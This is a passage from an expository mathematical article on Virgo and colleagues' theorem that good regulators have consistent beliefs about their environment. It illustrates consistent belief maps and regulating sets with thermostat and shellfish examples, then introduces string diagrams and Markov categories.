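The left side is what correct reasoning leaves possible, given the old belief ψ(x), the agent's action r(x) in state x, and the sensor value s. The right side is the belief that the observer attributes to the agent's next state, u(x, s). This new belief may be vaguer than correct reasoning would make it, but it must not exclude anything that correct reasoning leaves possible.

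For example, the largest regulating set for acceptable temperatures 0 to 3 pairs state h with temperatures 0, 1 and 2, and state c with 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we take these sets of temperatures as ψ(h) and ψ(c), there are four cases to check.

| State and belief | Sensor value | Correct reasoning leaves | Next state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, {0,1,2} | L | {1} | h, {0,1,2} |
| h, {0,1,2} | H | {2,3} | c, {0,1,2,3} |
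| c, {0,1,2,3} | L | {0,1} | h, {0,1,2} |
| c, {0,1,2,3} | H | {2} | c, {0,1,2,3} |

In every row, the next belief includes every possibility that correct reasoning leaves open, so the map is consistent. The agent also loses information in every row. In the first, for example, correct reasoning shows that the temperature is exactly 1, but the thermostat's next belief again allows 0, 1 or 2.

The map ψ(h) = {1}, ψ(c) = {2} is consistent without forgetting, because the pairs (h,1) and (c,2) lead to each other. If we required exact updating after every sensor value that the beliefs allow, the only other consistent belief map for the thermostat in its own room would be the one that makes both beliefs absurd. The probabilistic definitions do require exact updating, and Biehl and Virgo note that theirs therefore excludes approximate inference.

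Allowing the agent to forget also lets it forget everything. If ψ(x) = Z for every x, the right-hand side of the condition is always Z, so the map is consistent for any agent and any attributed model. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that an agent knows anything. The agent's goal, discussed below, limits how much it can forget.

### Sensor values that the beliefs rule out

With ψ(h) = {1}, an agent in state h expects heating to bring the temperature to 2 and the sensor to give H. If the sensor gives L instead, update({1}, heat, L) is the empty set, because no state in {1} leads to L. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the consistency condition holds whatever the agent believes next. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor call such a sensor value subjectively impossible. It may well occur in the real environment, but the agent's beliefs and attributed model together exclude it.

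Virgo, Biehl and McGregor defend the same feature of their probabilistic definition, although it can seem too lenient if one expects a reasoner to respond sensibly to a surprise. They point out that Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event of probability zero, and they compare this to logic, where any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Biehl and Virgo argue similarly that if an input is impossible under an interpretation, that interpretation should imply nothing about what happens after the input.

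If B is non-empty, the exemption can't cover every sensor value, because each state in B leads to some sensor value and the condition applies to that value. The exemption is also harmless if the attributed model is the real environment and the agent's belief starts out true. The real next state is then always among those that correct reasoning allows, so the next belief is also true, and the agent never receives a sensor value that its beliefs rule out.

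Virgo, Biehl and McGregor mention two stricter alternatives. One lets some states of the machine have no interpretation, so that the belief after an impossible input can be undefined. The other adds conditions that make the belief meaningful even after such an input. Neither would obviously change the conclusion about the thermostat. After the unexpected L it stays in state h, which already has an interpretation because the thermostat also enters it in normal operation. The belief {1} is consistent with this reading, since the sensor gives L for temperatures 0 and 1, so it would also meet an added requirement that beliefs fit the latest sensor value. The leniency does matter when the attributed model is wrong, because surprises can then recur.

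### Consistent beliefs and correct beliefs

The definition of a consistent belief map depends on the agent and the attributed model (Z, f), but not on the real environment (Y, e). Virgo and colleagues separate the model from the environment to allow for agents that are outside their natural environment or have a mistaken model of the one they are in. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with much of the literature on the free energy principle, which describes living things as performing approximate Bayesian inference. That literature also attributes models to systems, but derives them from the actual environment, so the model and the environment cannot differ.

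Suppose the thermostat's heater breaks and blows cold air, so that both of the thermostat's actions now lower the temperature by one step until it reaches 0. The observer still attributes the beliefs ψ(h) = {1} and ψ(c) = {2}, with the original room as the model.

Suppose the thermostat starts in state h with the temperature at 1, so its belief is true. It tries to heat the room. According to the model, the temperature should rise to 2 and the sensor should give H, but the temperature falls to 0 and the sensor gives L. This leaves the thermostat in state h, so its belief is still {1}, which is now false. At every later step it tries to heat the room, the temperature stays at 0, and the sensor gives L. The thermostat therefore believes forever that the temperature is 1, although every sensor value contradicts its model. Its beliefs are still consistent, because neither the thermostat nor the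 attributed model has changed.

In the same broken room, the thermostat could have a vaguer belief map, with ψ(h) = {0,1} and ψ(c) = {2,3}, which is also consistent with the original room as the model. The thermostat still ends up in state h at temperature 0, but now its belief is true. It is also never surprised, because in its model heating from 0 leads to 1 and the sensor value L. A person who remembered this would conclude that the temperature was now 1, and would be surprised by a second L. The thermostat forgets it and returns to the belief {0,1}, which makes the next L possible too. An agent can therefore have true beliefs about the present state and a false model of how that state changes, and forgetting can hide the error from it.

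In the probabilistic version, beliefs can also be false without any surprise. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor describe a machine that counts how often each of two inputs occurs, and interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin whose tosses produce the inputs. If the inputs simply alternate, the belief attributed to the machine will converge on the coin being fair. The belief updates are consistent, but the attributed model can't represent the alternation because it treats the tosses as independent.

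In the broken room, a person would soon suspect the heater. The thermostat cannot revise its model, because f is a fixed part of the interpretation. But an observer can include the condition of the heater in the states of Z, so that each state consists of a temperature and either "working" or "broken". One consistent belief map for this larger model is

ψ(h) = {(1, working), (1, broken), (0, broken)}, ψ(c) = {(2, working)}.

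If the thermostat starts in state h at temperature 1, these beliefs remain true whether or not the heater works. The device and its behaviour are the same as before, so whether its beliefs are false depends partly on which beliefs the observer attributes to it.

### Goals and the subjective good regulator

To treat the thermostat as a regulator, we need to specify which temperatures it is supposed to maintain, as well as what it believes. Virgo and colleagues do this with a second function, the normative map φ: X → 𝒫(Z). When the agent is in state x, its goal is met if the environment is in one of the states in φ(x). For a thermostat that should keep the room at 1 or 2, φ(h) = φ(c) = {1,2}.

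If the goal concerns only the agent's own state, such as its body temperature, φ(x) is all of Z when x is acceptable and empty otherwise. Unlike ψ, the normative map doesn't have to meet any consistency condition, because a goal does not need to follow from evidence.

An agent with a consistent belief map ψ and a normative map φ is a subjective good regulator if

- ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every agent state x, and
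- ψ(x₀) is non-empty for at least one agent state x₀.

The first condition requires the agent to believe, in every state, that its goal is met. The second condition is needed because a map that makes every belief absurd is consistent and satisfies the first condition for any goal.

Consistency extends this to later steps. Suppose the agent starts in x₀, takes its action, and receives a sensor value that its beliefs allow. Correct reasoning then leaves at least one possibility, which the agent's next belief contains. That belief is therefore not absurd, so by the first condition it lies within the goal for the new state. The same argument applies at the next step, so the agent can continue indefinitely without believing that it has failed. Some of its states may have absurd beliefs, but it can enter them only after receiving a sensor value that its beliefs rule out.

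The thermostat with ψ(h) = {1} and ψ(c) = {2} is a subjective good regulator for the goal of keeping the room at 1 or 2. With the vaguer beliefs {0,1} and {2,3} it is not, because those beliefs allow temperatures 0 and 3, which are outside the goal. The vaguer beliefs are good enough if the goal is to keep the room from 0 to 3. Complete ignorance is always consistent, but it would be good enough only for a goal that every temperature meets.

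Biehl and Virgo's earlier definition is stricter. It represents the goal by numerical rewards, and the agent's action in each state must maximise expected reward over time, given its beliefs. A subjective good regulator only has to keep its goal satisfied, and no state in φ(x) is better than any other. Under both definitions, success is relative to the attributed model, so a successful agent may still do badly in the real environment.

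The thermostat with the broken heater remains a subjective good regulator under its original beliefs {1} and {2}, even though the room stays at 0, because it continues to believe that the temperature is 1. If the observer instead attributes to it the larger model and the beliefs given above, it no longer qualifies, because its belief in state h includes the possibility that the heater is broken and the temperature is 0.

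Calling an agent a subjective good regulator therefore attributes to it beliefs about the state of its environment, a goal, and actions that, according to those beliefs, keep the goal satisfied. It does not imply that the agent compares possible actions or makes any inference. The thermostat heats in state h because of the readout r, and would do so even if nobody interpreted it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) belongs to the same line of research, which develops the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of treating a system as if it were an agent. The paper describes this treatment as optional, with generally many ways to apply it to a given system.

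If the observer may choose the model freely, the definition excludes very little. A thermostat with its wiring reversed fails to keep the room's temperature at 1 or 2, but it is still a subjective good regulator for that goal if the attributed model is a room where heating lowers the temperature and cooling raises it. The observer then interprets state c as the belief that the temperature is 1 and state h as the belief that it is 2. If the observer may also choose the goal, every agent qualifies, because the observer can set both ψ(x) and φ(x) equal to Z. The definition becomes informative once the model and the goal are fixed in advance. Virgo and colleagues' theorem fixes both by taking the environment as the model and deriving the goal from the good set.

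## The theorem, its proof and what it assumes

Suppose an observer knows that the thermostat and its room are in a regulating set R, but can see only the thermostat. The observer can still narrow down the temperature, because it must be one that R pairs with the thermostat's present state. Virgo and colleagues use these sets of environment states as the agent's beliefs:

ψ(x) = {y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

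They obtain the agent's goal from the good set G in the same way:

φ(x) = {y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ G}.

The attributed model is the environment itself, so Z = Y and f = e.

The belief map ψ contains the same information as R, because R is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in ψ(x). Each set of pairs therefore corresponds to exactly one belief map, and the agent's belief is true exactly when the coupled system's state is in R.

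### Forward-closed sets and consistent beliefs

Most of the proof is in Lemma 3.2 of the paper, which applies to any set R of pairs, whether or not the pairs are good. The lemma is that R is forward-closed if and only if ψ is a consistent belief map with the environment (Y, e) as the model.

The proof starts from the definition of a forward-closed set and rewrites it until it becomes the definition of a consistent belief map. Each of these statements is equivalent to the one before:

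1. For every (x, y) in R, the pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
2. For every x in X and every y in ψ(x), the state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
3. For every x in X, every y in ψ(x) and every s in S, {y′ ∈ Y : (y′, s) = e(y, r(x))} ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).
4. For every x in X and every s in S, update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

Statement 1 is the definition of a forward-closed set, with the coupled system's update map written out. Replacing "(x, y) is in R" with "y is in ψ(x)", and doing the same for the next pair, gives statement 2. If ψ(x) is empty, both statements hold trivially for that x.

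In statement 2, s is the one sensor value that the environment produces from y and the action r(x), whereas in statement 3 it can be any sensor value. If s is the value that the environment produces, the set on the left contains only y′, and the inclusion repeats statement 2. Otherwise, the set is empty and the inclusion holds automatically.

The last step takes the union over y in ψ(x). For a given x and s, the right-hand side of statement 3 is the same for every such y, so the sets on the left are all subsets of it exactly when their union is. That union is update(ψ(x), r(x), s), which gives statement 4, the definition of a consistent belief map.

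Statement 2 shows most clearly why the lemma is true. It amounts to the condition that if the agent's belief is true now, its belief at the next step will also be true. The definition of consistency is based on how a careful person would reason, and the definition of a forward-closed set is based on where the dynamics lead. Both reduce to this condition when the attributed model is the real environment.

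The lemma depends on a definition of consistency that allows the agent to forget information. The set ψ(u(x, s)) contains every environment state that R pairs with the agent's new state, including some that could not have followed from the previous belief. If the definition required the new belief to equal the result of correct reasoning, many forward-closed sets would no longer give consistent belief maps.

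### The theorem

Theorem 3.4 states that R is a regulating set for G exactly when the agent is a subjective good regulator with the environment (Y, e) as its model, ψ as its belief map and φ as its normative map. Each definition has three conditions, and the proof matches them one by one.

| Good regulator | Subjective good regulator |
|---|---|
| R is forward-closed | ψ is a consistent belief map |
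| R is non-empty | ψ(x₀) is non-empty for some x₀ |
| R ⊆ G | ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x |

The lemma proves the first match. The second holds because R contains a pair (x₀, y₀) exactly when ψ(x₀) contains y₀. The third holds because R ⊆ G means that, for every x, G pairs x with every y that R pairs with it, or equivalently ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x).

One direction of the theorem is that every good regulator has a model. Given any regulating set, an observer can construct beliefs about the environment that change consistently and always satisfy the goal. Conversely, if an observer finds such beliefs and at least one of them is not absurd, the agent regulates its environment from any starting state in which its belief is true. The thermostat with reversed wiring has no regulating set for temperatures 1 and 2, so no observer can attribute suitable beliefs about the actual room to it. It qualified earlier only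 with an imaginary room as its model.

Computer scientists use a similar connection between beliefs and success to design controllers. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, study games in which a player sees only part of the game's state. The player's knowledge, or belief, is the set of states that fit the observations so far. After each move, the new set contains the states that could follow from the old set and fit the new observation, much as in the definition of update. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) describes how to win such a game when the aim is to avoid forbidden states. The player needs a collection of beliefs, none containing a forbidden state, such that for each belief some action is certain to lead to a belief in the collection.

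A controller built this way tracks all the information available to it, and the number of states it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states of the game. A room with five possible temperatures, for example, has 31 non-empty sets of temperatures, each a possible belief. The thermostat has only two states, but an observer can still attribute adequate beliefs to it because the definition doesn't require it to retain all the information it receives.

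### What the theorem leaves to the observer

The theorem implies that an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its actual environment. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer does not have to, and that a simpler model may be more useful. For example, once the thermostat alternates between (h,1) and (c,2), a model with two states, *cold* and *warm*, is enough. In this model, heating always leads to *warm* with the sensor value H, and cooling always leads to *cold* with the sensor value L. The beliefs ψ(h) = {cold} and ψ(c) = {warm} are consistent, and they predict every sensor value correctly without reference to the other three temperatures.

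The environment in the theorem also need not be the one the agent is in. If the agent would regulate a different environment when placed there, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment instead. A thermostat that would work in a thousand different rooms therefore has at least a thousand interpretations. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that interpretations in the probabilistic version are also not unique when they exist.

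### The thermostat's beliefs

Even with the actual room as the model, the thermostat's beliefs depend on the choice of regulating set. If temperatures 0 to 3 are good, three of the possible choices are:

- the two pairs {(h,1), (c,2)}, which give ψ(h) = {1} and ψ(c) = {2};
- the four pairs {(h,0), (h,1), (c,2), (c,3)}, which give ψ(h) = {0,1} and ψ(c) = {2,3};
- the seven pairs in the largest regulating set, which give ψ(h) = {0,1,2} and ψ(c) = {0,1,2,3}.

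The table shows the consistency check for each choice and for the set of all eight good pairs, which is not a regulating set. In each entry, the result of correct reasoning is on the left and the next belief is on the right.

| State, sensor value | Two pairs | Four pairs | Seven pairs | All eight good pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, L | ∅ ⊆ {1} | {1} ⊆ {0,1} | {1} ⊆ {0,1,2} | {1} ⊆ {0,1,2,3} |
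| h, H | {2} ⊆ {2} | {2} ⊆ {2,3} | {2,3} ⊆ {0,1,2,3} | {2,3,4} ⊄ {0,1,2,3} |
| c, L | {1} ⊆ {1} | {1} ⊆ {0,1} | {0,1} ⊆ {0,1,2} | {0,1} ⊆ {0,1,2,3} |
| c, H | ∅ ⊆ {2} | {2} ⊆ {2,3} | {2} ⊆ {0,1,2,3} | {2} ⊆ {0,1,2,3} |

With all eight pairs, both beliefs are {0,1,2,3}, so the agent always believes that its goal is met. But these beliefs are inconsistent. Heating from 3 leads to 4, so a person who knew only that the temperature was between 0 and 3, heated the room and received H would have to allow for 4, which the thermostat's next belief rules out. Removing 3 from ψ(h) makes the beliefs consistent and gives the seven-pair map. The procedure for finding the largest regulating set therefore also works on beliefs, by removing possibilities from which the agent would fail.

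Control theorists face a similar problem in keeping a machine safe. As *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a state can satisfy every safety constraint now and still lead to a violation whatever the controller does. Designers therefore look for a subset of the safe states that the controller can keep the system inside. The largest such subset is called the viability kernel. In an example from *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot moving away from a wall is safe at any distance, but one moving towards it needs enough room to stop.

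A larger regulating set gives less precise beliefs that are true from more starting states. With the two-pair set, the thermostat's beliefs specify the exact temperature, but they are true only if it starts at (h,1) or (c,2). With the seven-pair set, the beliefs are true from every starting state from which the thermostat succeeds, but in state c it believes only that the temperature is acceptable. An observer who waits three steps can use the precise beliefs wherever the thermostat started, because by then it is alternating between (h,1) and (c,2).

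### One agent in several environments

A thermostat may have to work in many different houses. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers this case if the environment's state includes a label for the house, though they do not treat the case separately.

Suppose that for each label k there is an environment (Yₖ, eₖ), all with the same actions and sensor values, and that the agent has a good set Gₖ and a regulating set Rₖ in each. We can combine these into one environment whose states are the pairs (k, y) with y in Yₖ. Its function is

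e((k, y), a) = ((k, y′), s), where (y′, s) = eₖ(y, a).

The label never changes, and the agent can learn about it only through the sensor values. The combined good set contains (x, (k, y)) whenever (x, y) is in Gₖ, and the combined regulating set contains it whenever (x, y) is in Rₖ. Since k stays the same and each Rₖ is forward-closed, the combined regulating set is forward-closed too. It is also non-empty and lies within the combined good set, so the theorem applies and gives

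ψ(x) = {(k, y) : (x, y) ∈ Rₖ}.

The agent's belief is now about both which environment it is in and that environment's state. If the agent can succeed in every environment from the same starting state x₀, then ψ(x₀) contains every label, so the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in.

The simplest example has two environments, k = 0 and k = 1, with no state besides the label. The agent has three states, *start*, 0 and 1, and only one action, which is to wait. At every step the sensor value is k. From *start* the agent moves to the state with the same number as the sensor value, and it stays there. Its state is good if it is *start* or equals k. The good set is therefore

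G = {(start,0), (start,1), (0,0), (1,1)}.

G is forward-closed, so we can take R = G. This gives ψ(start) = {0,1}, ψ(0) = {0} and ψ(1) = {1}, so one sensor value narrows the agent's belief from {0,1} to {k}. If the sensor value were always 0, the agent would move to state 0 in both environments and fail when k = 1. No regulating set could then contain both (start,0) and (start,1).

The agent in this example has to find out which environment it is in, because its goal depends on k. The thermostat with a heater that may be broken can succeed in both rooms without ever finding out which room it is in. With the heater broken, the temperature never rises, so if temperatures 0 to 3 are good, all eight good pairs form a regulating set. If we combine them with the seven pairs for the working heater, the beliefs in both h and c allow for a working heater and a broken one.

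Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, use the same construction for decision problems in which several models might be correct, such as planning how to protect an endangered bird when experts disagree about how its population behaves. They look for a single policy with the best worst-case performance across the models. They add a variable for the environment to the state, which turns uncertainty about the model into uncertainty about the starting state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) relies on this equivalence and defines the problem as a single environment with several possible starting states.

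The label k must stay constant for the agent to keep what it has learned. If k could change between steps, the agent would have to treat both values as possible again after each observation, unless it knew how k changes. Bovy and colleagues likewise assume that the correct model stays the same at every step, but some earlier work on robust decision-making lets it change.

### The assumptions

The definitions behind the theorem contain several assumptions, but the theorem does not require the agent to be optimal, the sets of states to be finite, or the dynamics to be linear.

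One assumption is that the system starts inside R. If it starts anywhere else, the agent's first belief is false, and the theorem does not imply that its belief will ever become true. Suppose we use the two-pair set and start the thermostat at (h,2). It believes that the temperature is 1 when it is actually 2. It heats the room to 3, enters state c, and now believes that the temperature is 2. It then cools the room to 2 and receives H, although its model predicted L. It stays in state c, and its belief {2} is now true. This recovery depends on how this particular thermostat and room interact. Baltieri and colleagues make recovery part of their stricter definition of regulation.

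Success must also last forever, so a single step outside the good set counts as failure. No organism meets this standard, since all of them die. An observer interested in a limited period can add a clock to the environment's state and count every pair as good once the period is over. The regulating set should then include a pair from the beginning of the period. Otherwise, the pairs after its end would be enough to make any agent a good regulator. Occasional failures within the period are harder to accommodate. A thermostat that lets the room get too warm for one minute a year has no regulating set containing its normal operation.

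The theorem assumes that time moves in discrete steps, each with one action and one sensor value. A forward-closed set is easy to define in continuous time as a set that no trajectory leaves. A consistent belief is harder to define there, because the discrete-time definition compares the beliefs before and after a sensor value. Virgo and colleagues note that machines have continuous-time and random versions, but describe their own results as somewhat specialised to deterministic machines in discrete time.

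The machines are also deterministic, but an agent that sees only part of its environment may still be unable to predict its next sensor value. To include unpredictable weather, for instance, we can let y contain the entire future sequence of weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth notes that one can remove randomness from the 1970 set-up in the same way, but only by giving up the assumption that the regulator sees the system's full state. Virgo and colleagues never make that assumption, so they can use this method. It still leaves out probabilities, because a regulating set contains the weather sequences that the agent can cope with but not how likely they are. Virgo and colleagues expect that extending the theorem to machines that specify only what is possible will be straightforward, but that extending it to probabilities will not.

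Finally, the boundary between agent and environment is fixed. The sets X and Y never change, and the two machines affect each other only through actions and sensor values. If cold weather damages the thermostat's circuits, the damage must count as an effect of a sensor value, even though this isn't measurement in the usual sense. Growth, reproduction and eating are awkward to describe this way because they move material across the boundary. Some theorists of life hold that an organism regulates its own organisation, including the processes that produce its boundary. Virgo and colleagues leave the mathematics of this to future work.

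### Comparison with the 1970 theorem

The table compares the two theorems and lists what is lost in moving from the older one to the newer.

| | Conant and Ashby | Virgo and colleagues | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Entropy of the outcome | Staying in the good set | Degrees of success |
| Optimality | Required | Not required | Limits on which actions a regulator may take |
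| Simplicity | No needless randomness | Not required | Limits on superfluous states |
| Observation | Full state of the system | Sensor values only | Certainty about the system's state |
| Model | A function from system states to actions | A set of environment states for each agent state | A single action for each system state |
| Memory | None | The agent's state | Independence from the starting state |
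| Belief updating | None | Required | A definition of "model" without an observer |

Replacing entropy with a good set returns to the first criterion that Conant and Ashby considered. Their version was stricter in one respect, because it required a good outcome for every disturbance, while a regulating set may cover only some starting states. A good set also divides agents only into those that succeed and those that fail, so it gives no way to rank successful thermostats. Ruffini keeps a numerical measure in a different form, rating a regulator higher the more it reduces the length of the shortest program that produces the system's output.

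Dropping optimality lets the theorem cover many more agents. *On good regulators and their relationship to models* (Kossowska, 2024) gives the abstract of a seminar in which Virgo presented an early version of the result. The abstract describes a family of classical results, including some in statistics, in which one infers a model from the fact that a system solves a problem optimally. Few organisms are optimal at anything, so a theorem that requires only success is more useful in biology. But a regulator that only has to succeed can ignore any information it doesn't need, including information that an optimal regulator would have to use to improve the outcome.

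Assuming that a regulator is both optimal and simple can support a stronger conclusion about what is inside it. In Wentworth's version with two rounds of input, an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory must store the probabilities of the system's states. Virgo and colleagues' theorem allows the agent to have any number of idle states and beliefs far less precise than its sensor values would allow, so it establishes only that a certain description of the agent is possible.

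Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a player who sees the full state of a game can avoid forbidden states without memory, but a player who sees only part of it may need memory. Conant and Ashby remarked that their general account of regulation also applies to cases with memory if the variables are suitably defined, but their proof covers a single response to a single state. Once the agent has memory, the same room at the same temperature can lead to success or failure depending on the agent's state.

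In the thermostat example, whether there is a map from system to regulator depends on the set of pairs. In the two-pair set, temperature 1 occurs only with h and temperature 2 only with c, so the agent's state, and therefore its action, is a function of the temperature. The same is true in the four-pair set. In the seven-pair set, temperatures 0, 1 and 2 each occur with both h and c, so the temperature does not determine the action. The agent is then not a model of the room in Conant and Ashby's sense, but it still has consistent beliefs about the room.

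### Systems that regulate themselves

Virgo and colleagues also draw the informal corollary that any system that successfully regulates itself has a model of its surroundings. For such a system, the good set depends only on the agent's state, but the beliefs are still about the environment. An observer can therefore interpret an organism that regulates only its own body as having beliefs about its surroundings.

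A shellfish lives on a shore where the tide switches between in and out at every step. If its shell is open while the tide is out, the animal dries out and dies. Otherwise, it opens its shell if it was closed and closes it if it was open. We can describe this with three agent states, *open*, *closed* and *dead*, and two sensor values, *dry* and *wet*. The sensor value is *dry* only when the shell is open and the tide is out. Every pair of agent state and tide in which the animal is alive is good.

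An animal that is open while the tide is in will be closed when the tide is out, open when it is next in, and so on forever. If it is open while the tide is out, it dies. If it is closed while the tide is in, it opens as the tide goes out and dies one step later. The only regulating set is therefore {(open, in), (closed, out)}, which gives ψ(open) = {in} and ψ(closed) = {out}. The animal's goal does not constrain the tide, since φ(open) and φ(closed) both contain *in* and *out*, but the animal qualifies as a subjective good regulator only if its beliefs about the tide are exact. If ψ(open) also contained *out*, the animal would have to allow for its own death at the next step, and no belief held in the state *dead* satisfies the goal.

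The shellfish gets no useful information from its environment, because its sensor value is always *wet* while it is alive. Engineers call this open-loop control, meaning control without feedback. Kossowska's seminar abstract lists it among the apparent counterexamples to the idea that good regulators have models. Here the model is in the shell's timing, which matches the tide's. The beliefs need not always be so precise. For an organism that could survive in any environment, the corollary holds even if the organism believes only that anything is possible.

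Virgo and colleagues suggest a connection with enactive cognitive science, which holds that an organism's surroundings have meaning for it because it has to keep itself alive. Enactivists are often suspicious of talk about internal models, but Virgo and colleagues derive the model from the dynamics of the organism and its environment, rather than using it to explain how the organism behaves.

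## String diagrams and Markov categories

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor wrote their earlier, probabilistic definition of consistent beliefs in the language of Markov categories, a mathematical framework for describing how uncertain processes combine. Fritz (2019) named these categories and gave their standard definition in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*. Virgo and colleagues prove their theorem with sets and functions, so they don't need this language and use only one of its diagrams. But in this language, a single equation can cover both their set-based beliefs and probabilistic ones.

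### Objects, arrows and composition

A category consists of objects and arrows. Each arrow has one object as its source and one as its target, and f: A → B means that f is an arrow from A to B. In the most familiar category, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. The thermostat's readout r: X → A, for instance, is an arrow from its set of states to its set of actions.

If one arrow ends where another begins, they compose. From f: A → B and g: B → C we get g ∘ f: A → C, which means "f first, then g". Composition obeys two laws:

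- With three arrows in a row, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair we compose first, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f.
- Every object A has an identity arrow id from A to A, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. For sets, it is the function that returns its input.

The definition of a category doesn't require arrows to be functions. For example, the objects can be towns and the arrows routes between them. Composing two routes then means following one after the other, and the identity arrow for a town means staying there. In the categories used to model beliefs, an arrow is a process whose output may be uncertain.

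### Wires and boxes

An agent and its environment run side by side, so we also need parallel composition. A symmetric monoidal category is a category with a well-behaved form of parallel composition. Any two objects A and B have a combined object A ⊗ B, which for sets is the set of pairs A × B. Any two arrows f: A → B and g: C → D have a combined arrow f ⊗ g from A ⊗ C to B ⊗ D, which runs f and g independently. There is also a swap arrow from A ⊗ B to B ⊗ A, and a unit object I that adds nothing when combined with another object. For sets, I is a set with one element.

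In a string diagram, each object is a wire and each arrow is a box, with inputs on the left and outputs on the right. Joining an output of one box to an input of another composes them in sequence, and placing one box above another composes them in parallel. A swap is a pair of crossing wires, an identity arrow is a wire with no box on it, and the unit I is no wire at all. An arrow from I to A is therefore a box with an output but no input. (Fritz draws the same diagrams from bottom to top, as does *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026).)

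Drawing string diagrams saves much of the algebra, because different formulas for the same thing often have the same picture. Both sides of the first law above become three boxes in a row. Similarly, if a diagram has f followed by g on an upper wire and h followed by k on a lower one, we can compose along the wires first or across them first, and the two resulting formulas are always equal. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor explain that we may stretch, bend and cross wires freely, as long as none turns back towards the left. A string diagram is therefore an exact mathematical expression, and we can calculate with it by redrawing it.

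### The coupled system as a diagram

Virgo and colleagues' diagram shows one time step of the coupled system. Two wires enter on the left, X for the agent's state and Y for the environment's state.

The X wire splits in two at a black dot, which copies the agent's state. One copy goes into the box r, which turns it into an action on a wire A. This wire and the Y wire go into the box e, which has two outputs. The environment's new state leaves the diagram on the right, and the sensor value S goes into the box u together with the other copy of the agent's state. The box u outputs the agent's new state, which also leaves on the right.

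The table traces the thermostat through this diagram, starting from state h and temperature 1. It leaves out the crossings that put the wires in the right order for each box.

| Step | Wires after the step | Values on the wires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X, Y | h, 1 |
| Copy the agent's state | X, X, Y | h, h, 1 |
| Apply r to the second copy | X, A, Y | h, heat, 1 |
| Apply e to the action and the temperature | X, S, Y | h, H, 2 |
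| Apply u to the first copy and the sensor value | X, Y | c, 2 |

The agent's state is copied because it is an input to both r, which outputs the action, and u, which outputs the next state. This thermostat doesn't need the branch to u, since its next state depends only on the sensor value, but an agent that remembers anything from earlier steps does. The diagram also shows the fixed boundary between the two machines, because A and S are the only wires between the agent's boxes, r and u, and the environment's box, e.

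### Copying, deleting and chance

Copying needs more care once boxes can behave at random. A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category in which every object has a copy arrow, from A to A ⊗ A, and a delete arrow, from A to I. These obey the following laws:

- Copying a value and deleting one of the copies has no effect.
- Swapping the two copies has no effect.
- To make three copies, we can copy either of the first two again.
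- Copying or deleting a pair is the same as copying or deleting each member separately.
- Running any process and deleting its output is the same as deleting its input.

Fritz credits earlier versions of this definition to Peter Golubtsov and to Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs. Cho and Jacobs called these structures affine CD-categories, where "CD" stands for "copy/discard". Virgo, Biehl and McGregor point out that copying and deleting need not be available in other settings that use string diagrams, such as quantum mechanics, so the laws are worth stating even though they may seem obvious.

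The last law lets us erase any box whose outputs are all deleted. It also guarantees that every process gives some output for every input. For probabilities, it means the chances of the outputs must add up to 1.

No such law holds for copying. As Baltieri and colleagues remark, copying the result of a die roll is not the same as rolling two dice. A die roll is an arrow from I to the set {1, …, 6}. If we copy its output, we get one of the six pairs (1,1), (2,2), …, (6,6), each with probability 1/6. If we run the box twice, we get one of 36 pairs, each with probability 1/36.

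This difference gives the definition of a deterministic arrow: f is deterministic if copying its output is the same as copying its input and applying f to each copy. The definition doesn't use probability, so it applies in every Markov category.

### Probability and possibility side by side

Two Markov categories matter most for beliefs. In FinStoch, the objects are finite sets, and an arrow from A to B assigns each element of A a probability distribution over B. Such an arrow is a Markov kernel, which *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss* (2025) describes as a function with random outcomes. In Rel⁺, the objects can be any sets, and an arrow from A to B assigns each element of A a non-empty set of possible outputs in B.

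| | FinStoch | Rel⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow f from A to B | probabilities f(b ∣ a), adding up to 1 for each a | a non-empty set f(a) of members of B |
| f, then g | (g ∘ f)(c ∣ a) = Σ g(c ∣ b) f(b ∣ a), summed over b | (g ∘ f)(a) = {c : c ∈ g(b) for some b ∈ f(a)} |
| f beside k | the product f(b ∣ a) k(d ∣ c) | all pairs (b, d) with b ∈ f(a) and d ∈ k(c) |
| Copying a | (a, a) with probability 1 | {(a, a)} |
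| Arrow from I to A | a probability distribution over A | a non-empty subset of A |

Suppose the temperature of an unheated room drops one step each hour with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same. The temperature starts at 2. After two hours, it is still 2 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and 0 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. It can reach 1 by dropping only in the first hour or only in the second, and each route has probability 3/16, so the total is 6/16. Composition in FinStoch adds the probabilities of the routes in this way.

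In Rel⁺ we record only that a room at 2 may go to 1 or stay at 2, and that a room at 1 may go to 0 or stay at 1. A room that starts at 2 may therefore be at 0, 1 or 2 after two hours. Two routes lead to 1, but one would be enough to make it possible. Fritz expresses this by writing 1 for "possible" and 0 for "impossible", and setting 1 + 1 = 1. With this rule, the composition sum for FinStoch also works for Rel⁺.

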